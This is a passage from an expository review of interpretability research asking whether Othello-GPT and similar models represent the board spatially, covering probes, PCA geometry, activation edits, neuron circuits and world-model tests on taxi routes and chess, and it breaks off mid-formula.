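A conventional Othello program can keep its squares anywhere in memory. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz imagine one that stores a corner square at address 1000 and the square beside it at address 5000. The addresses don't reflect the squares' positions on the board, and the program's rules encode all the spatial relations. To find the square above row *r*, column *c*, the program looks up row *r* − 1, column *c*, whatever its address.

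Other programs use the layout of memory to compute moves across the board. A common method is to pack the board into 64 consecutive bits, one row after another, so that shifting all the bits by eight places moves every disc by one row. The program relies on this order, so shuffling the bits would break it.

Othello-GPT could resemble either kind of program. It encodes each square as a direction in a 512-dimensional space, which has room for 64 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions were arranged that way, no two would be more alike than any other two, as with scattered addresses. Alternatively, neighbouring squares could have similar directions. Beckmann and Queloz argue that they do, and that this is evidence that the network represents the board. They call this the *argument from isomorphism*, after the mathematical term for a match in structure.

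### A flat picture of 64 directions

Researchers use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to plot 512-dimensional directions in two or three dimensions. The method treats each direction as a point and finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it along which they are next most spread out, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two lines gives a flat picture that keeps as much of the spread as any flat picture can. Points that overlap in the picture may still be far apart in the original 512 dimensions.

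In an appendix, Li and colleagues applied PCA to the weights of their probes, plotted one point for each square, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The lines formed something like the board's grid for the trained networks, but they also formed a "somewhat jumbled version" of it for an untrained network.

Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis at the seventh layer, using Nanda and colleagues' "mine" and "yours" probes. In two dimensions, the rows and columns formed roughly straight lines, making a much clearer grid than in the original analysis. The newer probes also suit this analysis better, because linear probes for black and white mostly detect which squares are occupied.

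The untrained network is a serious problem for the argument, because its grid can't come from anything it learned. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. If C3 is full, for example, C4 is more likely to be full too. A probe that can't read C4 cleanly will do better if it also uses signs that C3 is full, and its weights will then resemble the weights for C3. Beckmann and Queloz accept that their probing method might have produced some of their own pattern in this way. They also say they didn't test whether the network relies on the arrangement.

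### Measuring the resemblance

Lee and colleagues replaced the picture with measurements. Their probe doesn't have separate weights for every square and state but builds its readings from shared parts: a list of numbers **r** for each square, a list **f** for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and one table *M* that converts the activations into a small grid of numbers *B*. The score for square *s* in state *c* is

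score(*s*, *c*) = **r**<sub>*s*</sub><sup>T</sup> *B* **f**<sub>*c*</sub>

This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state. It has a little over half as many weights as the linear probe and still classifies 99% of squares correctly.

For each square, they then picked the squares with the most similar lists, as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these were true neighbours, compared with about 11% expected from random picks. They also found that the row and column gaps between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar the two lists were.

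Two controls test how much of this could arise without the network. In the first, Lee and colleagues kept real board positions but replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, in which each square and state had its own random direction. The gaps still accounted for 24% of the variation. In the second, they also removed the correlations between squares by training the probe on boards with each square's state chosen at random, and the figure fell to 3%. So the positions that occur in play can produce a fair amount of board-like geometry by themselves, but the network seems to add a good deal more.

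The 54% is not a fixed property of the network, though, because the angles between the squares' lists can change a lot without affecting the probe's scores. This happens if we multiply every list by the same invertible matrix and adjust *M* to compensate. Cao and colleagues had this problem with the lists for the states, where one angle was 131° with one random seed and 105° with another, at the same accuracy. The controls help, since they used the same kind of probe, but a measure that such changes don't affect would be better.

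Lists were most alike for nearby squares in the same row, column or diagonal. On a flat map, for example, D3 is closer to C5 than to B5, but only B5 shares a line with D3. A code that favours lines fits the capture rules better than it fits a picture of the board. However, some of this pattern also appeared in the first control.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores squares and states separately, or that it uses the geometry they found.

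### Grids as a by-product

Research on language models shows that a grid can appear in a network's activations without being how the network solves the task. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" in a grid. They took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave a language model the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the model got better at predicting a neighbour of the current word, and PCA of its activations began to show the grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its codes, which allows it to do the task.

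*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" came right after "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". This always gives a valid answer, because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours. Two kinds of *attention head* (separate units within an attention step) do this. Previous-token heads add information about the previous word to each position, and induction heads use it to look up what came next last time.

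Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained, so the grid alone wasn't enough for the model to do the task well. Switching off the previous-token heads destroyed the grid. Arditi then gave 16 words random codes, without using a language model, and added to each code the average of its neighbours' codes. After this one step, PCA showed a clear four-by-four grid.

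Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does more than copy. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both layouts in the activations, along separate directions. They also inserted late activations from a prompt about the grid while the model processed a prompt about the ring. The model then favoured grid neighbours, even pairs that never appeared next to each other in the ring prompt. However, those pairs could have appeared next to each other in the grid prompt, so the inserted activations may have contained an answer that the model had already copied.

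*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such a grid for another task. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "go to the word two steps down", followed by a new case to solve. Open-weight models got about 40% right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, some got more than 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule, but they had trouble applying it to the grid in their own activations, a representation that Lepori and colleagues describe as "largely inert".

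Othello-GPT can't predict legal moves just by copying earlier pairs of moves, so its grid may well matter more. But its attention steps also combine information about squares that fill at similar times, and Arditi's simulation shows that even a little mixing can produce a grid.

### Maps from word counts

Simple statistics can also produce map-like codes during training. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out for word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model learns from how often words appear near each other. The relevant quantity for words *i* and *j* is roughly

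log( *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (*P*<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*j*</sub>) )

where *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how often they appear together and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> and *P*<sub>*j*</sub> are how often each appears at all. Suppose this depends only on the distance between two words along some scale, such as the number of months between April and June. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the embeddings are then waves along that scale, with the slowest usually first. For the 12 months, the first two components of month *i* are proportional to

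cos(2π*i*/12) and sin(2π*i*/12)

which puts the months in a circle, in order, like the hours on a clock.

Geography works in a similar way. In one model, the chance that two US states appear together in text depends only on the distance between their centres. Its main components looked much like those of real word embeddings and of a large language model's activations. The real systems had no map to learn from, but they could pick up the layout from text because people tend to mention nearby places together.

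The months still formed a circle after the statistics on how often any two months appear together were deleted. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the months' relations to these words are enough to put the months in order.

We can't apply the theory directly to Othello-GPT. It assumes that no place on the scale is special, whereas Othello games always start in the centre. Most squares also fill up in most complete games, so the relevant statistic would be which squares fill at similar times. Still, the theory suggests why two-dimensional plots can look tidy. If the slowest waves come first, the first two components show the broad layout, and any errors in the fine detail are in later components, which the plot leaves out.

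### Walkers on a lattice

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a case where we can calculate the ideal prediction exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a square lattice and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In the simplest version it must end where it started, and every path that does so is equally likely. A small transformer reads up to eight moves and predicts the next one.

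The ideal prediction depends only on the walker's position (*x*, *y*) and the number of steps left, τ. It has a neat form in the diagonal coordinates *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*, each of which goes up or down by 1 at every step:

*P*(move) = ¼ (1 − *u*Δ*u*/τ)(1 − *v*Δ*v*/τ)

For example, "right, right, up, left" takes the walker to (1, 1) with 16 steps remaining, so *u* = 2 and *v* = 0. The next step is right or up with probability 7/32 each, and left or down with probability 9/32 each. The same four moves in any other order give the same probabilities.

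The transformers learned to predict the next move about as well as possible, and they make each prediction in two stages. First, the attention step gives almost equal weight to all the moves so far and averages their codes. The codes for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so the average for the example is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. This is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. The attention step also records the number of moves, which together with the two coordinates of the average accounts for 86–99% of the variation in the activations at this point. Later layers convert the position into the odds for the next move.

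The task had two other versions, one in which the walker ends at either of two points and one in which it has to avoid obstacles. The position codes of well-trained networks trained on different versions scored 0.95–0.97 for similarity, where 1 means the same geometry apart from rotation and size. This was as high as for networks trained on the same version. The scores dropped sharply after the later layers, because each version needs different odds.

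The obstacles also make it possible to test whether the code contains only the odds for the next move. They block left and right at three points, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), so those odds are identical at all three, although the walker's longer-term prospects differ. The networks' position codes still kept the three points apart, so they contain more than the odds for the next move. But this doesn't mean that training favoured a full map, since the average of the moves also differs between the three points. The position may just be a by-product of a calculation that takes little compute.

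The network's design matters too. The study also trained 60 *recurrent* networks, which read the moves one at a time and update a running summary. They predicted about as well, and linear probes could read the position from them. But the position and the number of moves accounted for only 48–79% of the variation in their activations, and the position had no separate stage. So good prediction requires a network to track the position, but not to lay it out as a clean map.

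### Space, or statistics shaped like space

We can say that the transformers in the grid-walker study learned space, or that they learned statistics for prediction that happen to be shaped like space. For the walkers, these descriptions are equivalent, because a walker's past affects its future only through its current position and the time. A good summary for prediction is therefore already a position on the lattice.

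In Othello, the future of the game depends on whose turn it is and on the board state, which is a list of 64 entries rather than a point on a map. A network could store the entries in 64 unrelated directions and predict just as well, so the need to predict doesn't explain why neighbouring squares would have similar codes.

One possible explanation is that networks tend towards such codes by default. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are connected. A network could give the points arbitrary codes and keep the connections in a separate table *W*, so that the score for a link between *u* and *v* is Φ(*u*)<sup>T</sup>*W*Φ(*v*). Or it could drop the table and arrange the codes so that Φ(*u*)<sup>T</sup>Φ(*v*) is high for connected points. Both fit the training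 data. The networks tended to learn the second kind of code, which reflected the distance even between points that never appeared together. They did so even when the table would have been just as compact and easier to learn. If Othello-GPT has the same tendency, its grid may be a by-product of training and little evidence of how it finds legal moves.

The two readings therefore differ for Othello, and existing probes could help distinguish them. If the codes reflect only which squares fill at similar times, pairs that fill equally close in time should be equally alike, whether or not they share a line. If the codes reflect captures, squares that share a line should be more alike. If the codes form a map, A2 and B1 should be about as alike as other diagonal neighbours, such as A3 and B4, even though no capture can run from A2 to B1. There are only four such pairs, one near each corner, and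 the published averages combine them with the other 94 pairs of diagonal neighbours.

The codes are probably arranged more like the board than the positions alone would make them, but nobody has shown that the network depends on that arrangement. To test this, someone could remove what each square's code shares with its neighbours' codes, check that probes can still read every square, and see whether the network starts to get captures wrong.

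## Editing the internal board and tracing how it is computed

A probe might decode a board from Othello-GPT's activations even if the network doesn't use that board to make its predictions. Researchers test this with an *intervention*. They change the activations so that the probes decode a different board, run the rest of the network, and check whether it predicts the moves that are legal on the new board.

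### Flipping one disc

After the moves "E3 D3 C5", it is White's turn, so white discs are "mine" and black discs are "yours". If we change the network's record of D5 from a black disc to a white one, D6 should become illegal, because it would no longer trap anything, and B5 should become legal, because it would trap C5 against D5.

```
Before                   After
     3  4  5  6               3  4  5  6
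B    .  .  .  .          B    .  .  *  .
C    .  .  B  .          C    .  .  B  .
D    W  B  B  *          D    W  B  W  .
E    B  B  B  .          E    B  B  B  .
F    *  .  *  .          F    *  .  *  .
```

Nanda and colleagues make this kind of edit with a single addition after each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

Here *x* is the list of activations at the latest move, *w* is the linear probe's direction for "D5 is mine", and α sets the strength of the edit. The probe's score for "mine" is the weighted sum *w* · *x*, so the edit raises it by α|*w*|², and a large enough α makes the probe classify D5 as "mine". The added numbers come from a probe trained only to classify D5, so if B5 replaces D6 among the predictions, later steps probably computed that change from the edited record.

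To score an edit, researchers count the legal moves on the new board and take the same number of the network's most probable moves. The score is the number of illegal moves in that set plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, our example would score two errors, one for D6 and one for B5. The averages below come from sets of about 1,000 positions. The first two rows are from Li and colleagues, and the rest are from Nanda and colleagues. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the output of their two-layer probe matched the new board.

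| Edit | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding "empty" | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a capture just made | 1.69 | 0.49 |

For the last row, Nanda and colleagues subtracted a direction for "this disc has just turned over". The edit worked less well than the others, but it suggests that the network uses a record of recent captures as well as one of the board.

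The network can't have learned the legal moves for the boards in the second row by seeing them in training, because no legal game reaches them. Our edited board is also unreachable, because E3, D3, C5 is the only legal order in which those three squares can fill first, and it leaves D5 black. A network that applied rules to labels would still pass this test, and would also pass the one that left out every game opening with C5.

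The error count depends only on which moves rank highest, so it could miss a newly legal move whose probability is much too low. Lee and colleagues instead counted every square with a probability above 1% as a predicted move. They still got close to zero errors, even after changing several discs at once. They tried many edit strengths for each position, so this shows that a suitable edit exists, not that the same settings always work.

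### When edits fail

Editing a single layer usually isn't enough. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 in the fifth layer, and by the sixth layer the probe read the original colour again. The disc stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Attention steps keep bringing in information from earlier moves, and the edit doesn't change that information. Nanda and colleagues also needed to edit several layers, and suggest that the network may repair its own calculations after an intervention, as some language models do.

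Li and colleagues got the best results by starting near the middle of the network and editing every layer from there on. Edits that started earlier disturbed layers that didn't yet represent the board reliably. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probes decoded the new board, but too little computation remained for the predicted moves to reflect it.

This last failure suggests that the network still has to work out the legal moves from the board, since an edit needs further layers to take effect. If the apparent board were only the list of legal moves in another form, a late edit should change the predictions directly.

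The results of the Othello edits are less clear-cut than they sound, because the edits change the activations at one move across several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model divides a network's computation into a part that produces the model and a part that uses it, but the edits don't separate the two at a single point. They show that the board record can outweigh other information when researchers repeatedly change it in the same direction, though some information may still reach the output by another route.

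Whether a network relies on its internal board also depends on the game. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler versions. In the first, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and captures still turn discs over. The second keeps the usual rule for legal moves but never turns discs over. The third combines both changes. Probes read the board well in every version, but each simplification made edits to it less effective.

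This is easy to explain for the game in which discs never turn over. With the usual condition for legal moves, every such game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so the network can infer a disc's colour from its square without using a record of the board. The result is more surprising for the game with the new placement rule and captures, because its legal moves depend on who owns which disc. But that game turns over only 0.27 discs per move, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello, so a network could often predict legal moves from a simpler record of who played where. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network comes to depend on an internal board when learning to predict moves pushes it to compress the game's history into one.

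### Maps of what matters

If changing one disc in the record changes the predictions, researchers can repeat the edit for every square and measure which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues call the result a *latent saliency map*. For a predicted move with probability *p*₀, they edit square *s*, find the new probability *p*<sub>*s*</sub>, and colour the square according to

*S*<sub>*s*</sub> = *p*₀ − *p*<sub>*s*</sub>

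In our position, D6 is legal because D5 and D4 are black and D3 is white. Turning D5 white or D3 black would make D6 illegal. Turning D4 white would not, since D6 would still trap D5. An accurate map for D6 should therefore highlight D5 and D3 but not D4. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the network trained on random games, where the maps highlighted the squares that made a move legal but only the nearest of several trapped discs. If a move captures along two lines, breaking only one leaves it legal, so the map can miss both lines.

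The maps for the network trained on championship games were messier. The squares that made a move legal usually stood out, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, because a good move depends on much more of the board than a legal one does. Some of the extra squares may also be noise, since probes recover the board state less accurately from that network.

The grid in these maps comes from the researchers, who calculate 60-odd separate numbers and draw them in the shape of a board. The maps look spatial, with a predicted move at one end of a bright line of squares, but a program with an arbitrary label for each square and a separate rule for each capture would produce exactly the same picture.

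The edits have the same limitation, because they change what the record contains but not how its entries relate to each other. Lee and colleagues also edited the board through the shared parts of their probe, by attaching a different state to a square's code. Ordinary directions worked about as well, so this isn't evidence that the network itself stores squares and states separately.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once and found that probe directions from one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. One of their pairs was ordinary Othello and a copy with shuffled square names. The board codes for the two versions had an average similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation, compared with 0.68 for random codes. They then fed the network ordinary games and applied a single rotation to all its activations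 at one layer. At every layer but the last, this made the network predict the corresponding moves of the shuffled game almost perfectly.

The network's calculations therefore don't depend on the names of the squares, as we would expect from the relabelling argument. But this doesn't mean that they depend on the squares' positions, because sixty-four codes at right angles to each other have no spatial organisation, and a rotation can match any such set to any other.

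### Legal moves before the board

Edits are also relevant to the finding that, in the second half of the game, the legal moves can become readable at an earlier layer than the full board. To check whether their standard for the board was too strict, Nanda and colleagues tried requiring only 90% of the squares to be right, and then only the squares that made the current moves legal. The moves still often became readable first.

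If the network uses shortcuts on crowded boards, they might combine the fact that a square is empty with a rough cue, such as whether it lies on the edge or is surrounded by "mine" discs. Yet flipping a disc on the internal board still changes the predictions correctly after move 30, with only 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may provide a first answer, which later layers refine using the internal board. The network may also have learned the shortcuts to compensate for trouble keeping that board accurate late in the game.

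Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can also read which condition an illegal move breaks. They leave editing the probes' directions to future work. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the network uses a separate signal for legality or whether the probes detect only information that follows from the board and the predictions.

### How the record is put together

To see how the network produces its board, researchers trace *circuits*, groups of parts that carry out one step of a calculation. Much of this work concerns *neurons*, which make up the second step of each layer. Othello-GPT has 2,048 per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations. When the result is high enough, the neuron *fires*, which means it adds its own fixed list of numbers to the activations.

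The circuit for detecting empty squares is the simplest, because the network only needs to gather the tokens that have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. A probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from full ones rose from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% immediately after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which helps determine who placed each disc.

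Ownership is harder to compute because captures change it. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one case in which three consecutive moves were adjacent and in a line. The first attention step fetched the three moves and marked each as the current player's or the opponent's. A later step combined the marked moves like a logical AND to detect that the middle disc had changed owner.

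*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines a cruder rule. It begins with a single position in which the network's record of C4 was undecided after the first layer but showed "yours" after the second. A neuron in the second layer accounted for part of this change. It follows the rule:

*If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

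The parts fit together as follows:

1. A first-layer neuron fires when A4 is the latest move, which pushes the second-layer neuron to fire too.
2. Three attention heads carry forward the information that someone has already played B4.
3. If nobody has, another first-layer neuron fires and holds the second-layer neuron back.
4. If nothing holds it back, the second-layer neuron adds numbers that shift the record of all three squares towards "yours".

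The rule is a reasonable guess because a move on A4 often captures discs in the column below it, but it doesn't depend on who owned those discs or whether the capture ran down the column. In seven of 50 sampled games, the neuron fired even though B4 or C4 still belonged to the player about to move. Later layers corrected the error each time, by the fifth layer at the latest. The rule also explains only 20–25% of the change in the original example. Two other neurons with similar effects on the same column also contributed.

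### A bag of heuristics

This neuron was a case study in a wider 2024 reverse-engineering project, whose leading hypothesis was that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag" of many independent heuristics. The A4 rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, so the network has to use different neurons when the same pattern occurs one column to the right, with A5 played above two occupied squares.

The project found a similar arrangement in the later layers, where the network works out legal moves. It looked for neurons that fire when the board contains a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as the line of discs that lets White play D6 in our example. It found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns the project counted. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the threshold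 was lowered to 0.9 and neurons that detect patterns for more than one move were included.

The true coverage is probably higher. The total of 1,036 includes patterns for all 64 squares, but 76 of these are for the four central squares, where nobody can ever move, so no neuron could learn to detect them. Without them, the stricter figure becomes about 81% of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal.

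Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. So the neurons promote their own moves, but each has only a small effect. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised its move's probability by 15% on average. The project suggested that these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly, since in random games every legal move should have the same probability.

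*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search. For each neuron, it fits a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is D5 yours?", that predicts how strongly the neuron fires. The questions can be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the trees' outputs replaced those of these 913 neurons, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons harmed its predictions much more.

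A finer test used two patterns that each make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. It switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second, so the neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But in over 90% of the first group, the move kept at least a hundredth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

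Some of the neurons without a good tree may follow rules too long for the trees, which apply at most four tests in a row. A move that traps three discs, for example, depends on five squares: the one that must be empty, the three with opposing discs, and the one at the far end.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) only partly agrees. Maar also tests neurons against rules about captures, each specified by a square, a direction and the number of discs to turn over. But according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar also found "flip" circuits, which work across the whole board and carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. The decision trees can't describe such circuits, so the network is probably more than a collection of separate rules.

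This doesn't yet show that the record is spatial. Because "mine" and "yours" swap each time the turn changes, updating the record requires the same operation on every occupied square, wherever it is. A list of 64 unrelated entries would need the same update.

### Why one rule per place looks like a substitute

A row on an Othello board works the same way as the row below it. Anyone who understands the board as a space and knows how a capture works in row D doesn't have to learn it again for row E.

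A network with a separate neuron for each square doesn't use the fact that the same rule applies at every square. It could learn the rule for A4 without learning the equivalent rule for A5, or get one right and the other slightly wrong, as we would expect of a symbolic substitute.

But some of the evidence for place-specific rules comes from methods that could not have found a general rule for captures. The 2024 project deliberately selected neurons that detected patterns for only one move. The decision trees test named squares, so they can represent "D5 is yours" but not "the next square in this direction is yours".

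Another reply is that a transformer like Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board move by move over a full game. A person following a game from a list of moves can update the board after each one, which may take 60 updates in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, would need as many layers as there are moves to do the same.

The network also cannot start from the finished board for the previous move, because each layer reads only the previous layer's output, at the current move and earlier ones. If the board is complete after the sixth layer, the calculation for move 20 cannot use the finished board for move 19 until the seventh layer, when the board for move 20 should already be complete. The network therefore has to build each board mostly from unfinished information about earlier ones. Making many rough estimates in parallel and correcting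 them in later layers may be a sensible way to do that.

Even a general rule would need many copies, because the network has to check every empty square at once and can't run a loop that applies the same neurons to one square after another. Convolutional networks avoid this by applying one set of weights at every place in an image. A transformer also reuses its weights, but across the positions in a sequence, which for Othello-GPT are moves rather than squares. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, which is more than enough for a separate detector for each of the 960 patterns, and a general method might not need fewer weights.

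This reply convincingly explains why the network has place-specific neurons, which makes them weaker evidence against spatial representation than they first seem. Many cells in an animal's visual system also respond to a pattern at only one place, and vision is still spatial. But the reply doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents space. If the network's design prevents it from using the fact that the same rules apply everywhere on the board, then it predicts moves without using that fact.

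A symbolic substitute is currently the better description of the step from board to legal moves, because detectors for particular squares cover most of the patterns and nobody has found a general rule. How the network builds its board is less clear, since the A4 rule is only one case and Maar's circuits seem to work differently. Comparing the rules for different parts of the board in detail would help. If the neurons for column 5 had the same quirks as those for column 4, including the same tendency to respond regardless of who owns the discs, this would suggest that something in the network processes the columns the same way. It wouldn't be conclusive, because training could have produced the same shortcut separately in each column.

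## How the models extrapolate to new tasks

A chess network doesn't always use the board that researchers can decode from it, even when that board is accurate. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a program played White against chess networks until they replied with an illegal move. The program chose the legal moves that would most confuse a probe, which decoded the board from the network's last layer. For networks that had learned next-token prediction from at least eight million games, more than 80% of the illegal replies were also illegal on the decoded board. Because the probe read the last layer, the board may have become accurate too late for the network to use it.

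The successful edits to Othello-GPT's internal board are better evidence that the network uses it, but only for the task it learned in training. Someone who pictures an Othello board can also use the picture for other tasks, such as judging who holds more of the top half. A network with separate neurons for each square may be able to reuse much less. New tasks can therefore distinguish between models that make identical predictions on the original task.

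### Different histories, same position

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that predicting legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only continuations long enough to fill a column reveal that it doesn't track the board.

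Their tests therefore compare whole continuations. A model "accepts" one if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, here 1%.

- *Compression* takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* takes two histories that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts only after the first. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

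The random Connect Four program has a recall of zero, because it accepts everything after every history.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to three transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, one per street. The transformers never received coordinates. The street plan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes without varying traffic found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

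They also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The last column of the table shows how often a whole route or game stayed valid when each of the network's choices had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
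| Taxi: varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello: random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Some of the low scores can be explained by something other than a poor spatial representation. A network trained only on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that makes the trip longer, which lowers its recall. The compression test is also very strict, since a pair of histories fails if the network rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations. The random-walk network scores 1.00 when the test covers only the next turn and 0.50 when it covers whole routes.

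Failures on detours are harder to explain away, because the network only has to choose turns that exist and stop in the right place. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network did much better, but only 74% of its routes were valid when three turns in four were detours.

### The street map behind the routes

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its true place and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds the new street that lets the route continue for longest. Some streets on the resulting map started out northwest but led to a place in the east, and others would need flyovers.

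As a control, Vafa and colleagues took routes from the real street plan and inserted wrong directions at random, at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. Occasional mistakes by a network with a good map therefore would not produce the errors in the network's map.

The drawing doesn't necessarily show something inside the network, since the algorithm assumes that there is one fixed map to find and the network may not have one. But the result is still evidence about space, unlike the compression and distinction tests, which would give the same scores if every intersection and direction had an arbitrary name. If the network placed intersections in a consistent layout and used it to choose turns, we'd expect its mistakes to fit compass directions at least roughly.

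### Othello with detours

The Othello network trained on random games passed every test. The network trained on championship games failed, but its failure under detours is less severe than it looks. When a tenth of the moves were detours, it had a 5% chance of playing a fully legal game. Assuming 60 moves per game, that corresponds to an error rate of about 5% per move, close to the 5.17% Li and colleagues had already measured for this network on ordinary championship games. When half of the moves were detours, only 1% of games stayed legal, or roughly a 14% error rate per move, so unfamiliar positions do seem to increase its errors.

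Its compression score of zero is also ambiguous. Two openings that reach the same board may come from players of different strength, and a network that predicts human moves can be more accurate if it treats the two openings differently.

Chess networks show the same dependence on familiar games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tested a network trained on 16 million human games against an opponent that moved at random. The network made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with openings from its training data and in 50% of games that began with 60 random moves.

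The study also casts some doubt on Othello-GPT's success. Vafa and colleagues had tested it with "adversarial" detours, which replace the network's choice with the legal move it considers least likely, and the version trained on random games still did almost perfectly. In chess, this attack was usually about as effective as playing random moves. A stronger attack looks ahead and picks the move after which the network gives the most probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random chess games, the least-likely-move attack succeeded 52% of the time and the look-ahead attack 97%. The look-ahead attack would be a fairer test of Othello-GPT.

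Training on random data also has drawbacks. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied language models that plan how to rearrange blocks. Models trained on one kind of random-walk data stayed accurate at judging which actions were possible when problems had more blocks than they had seen in training. But models trained on uniform random walks never reached the goal in these larger problems.

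### Learning a new rule from a few examples

Vafa and other colleagues followed this work in 2025 with the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model learns instead of what it already predicts. One of the researchers says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that a model useful for science would need "a world model to adapt to any possible task".

The method relies on *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a network on a new task, usually with few examples. For Othello, it works as follows:

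1. Give each board the answer "yes" or "no" at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the answer for the board it leads to.
3. Ask the copy about other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of random answers, starting from a fresh copy each time.

If the copy generalises by the board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same answer. Let φ(*x*) be the board after the moves *x*, and let *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) be the answer of the copy that was fine-tuned on dataset *D*. The two scores are

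R-IB = E<sub>*D*</sub> E<sub>φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)</sub> [*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′)]

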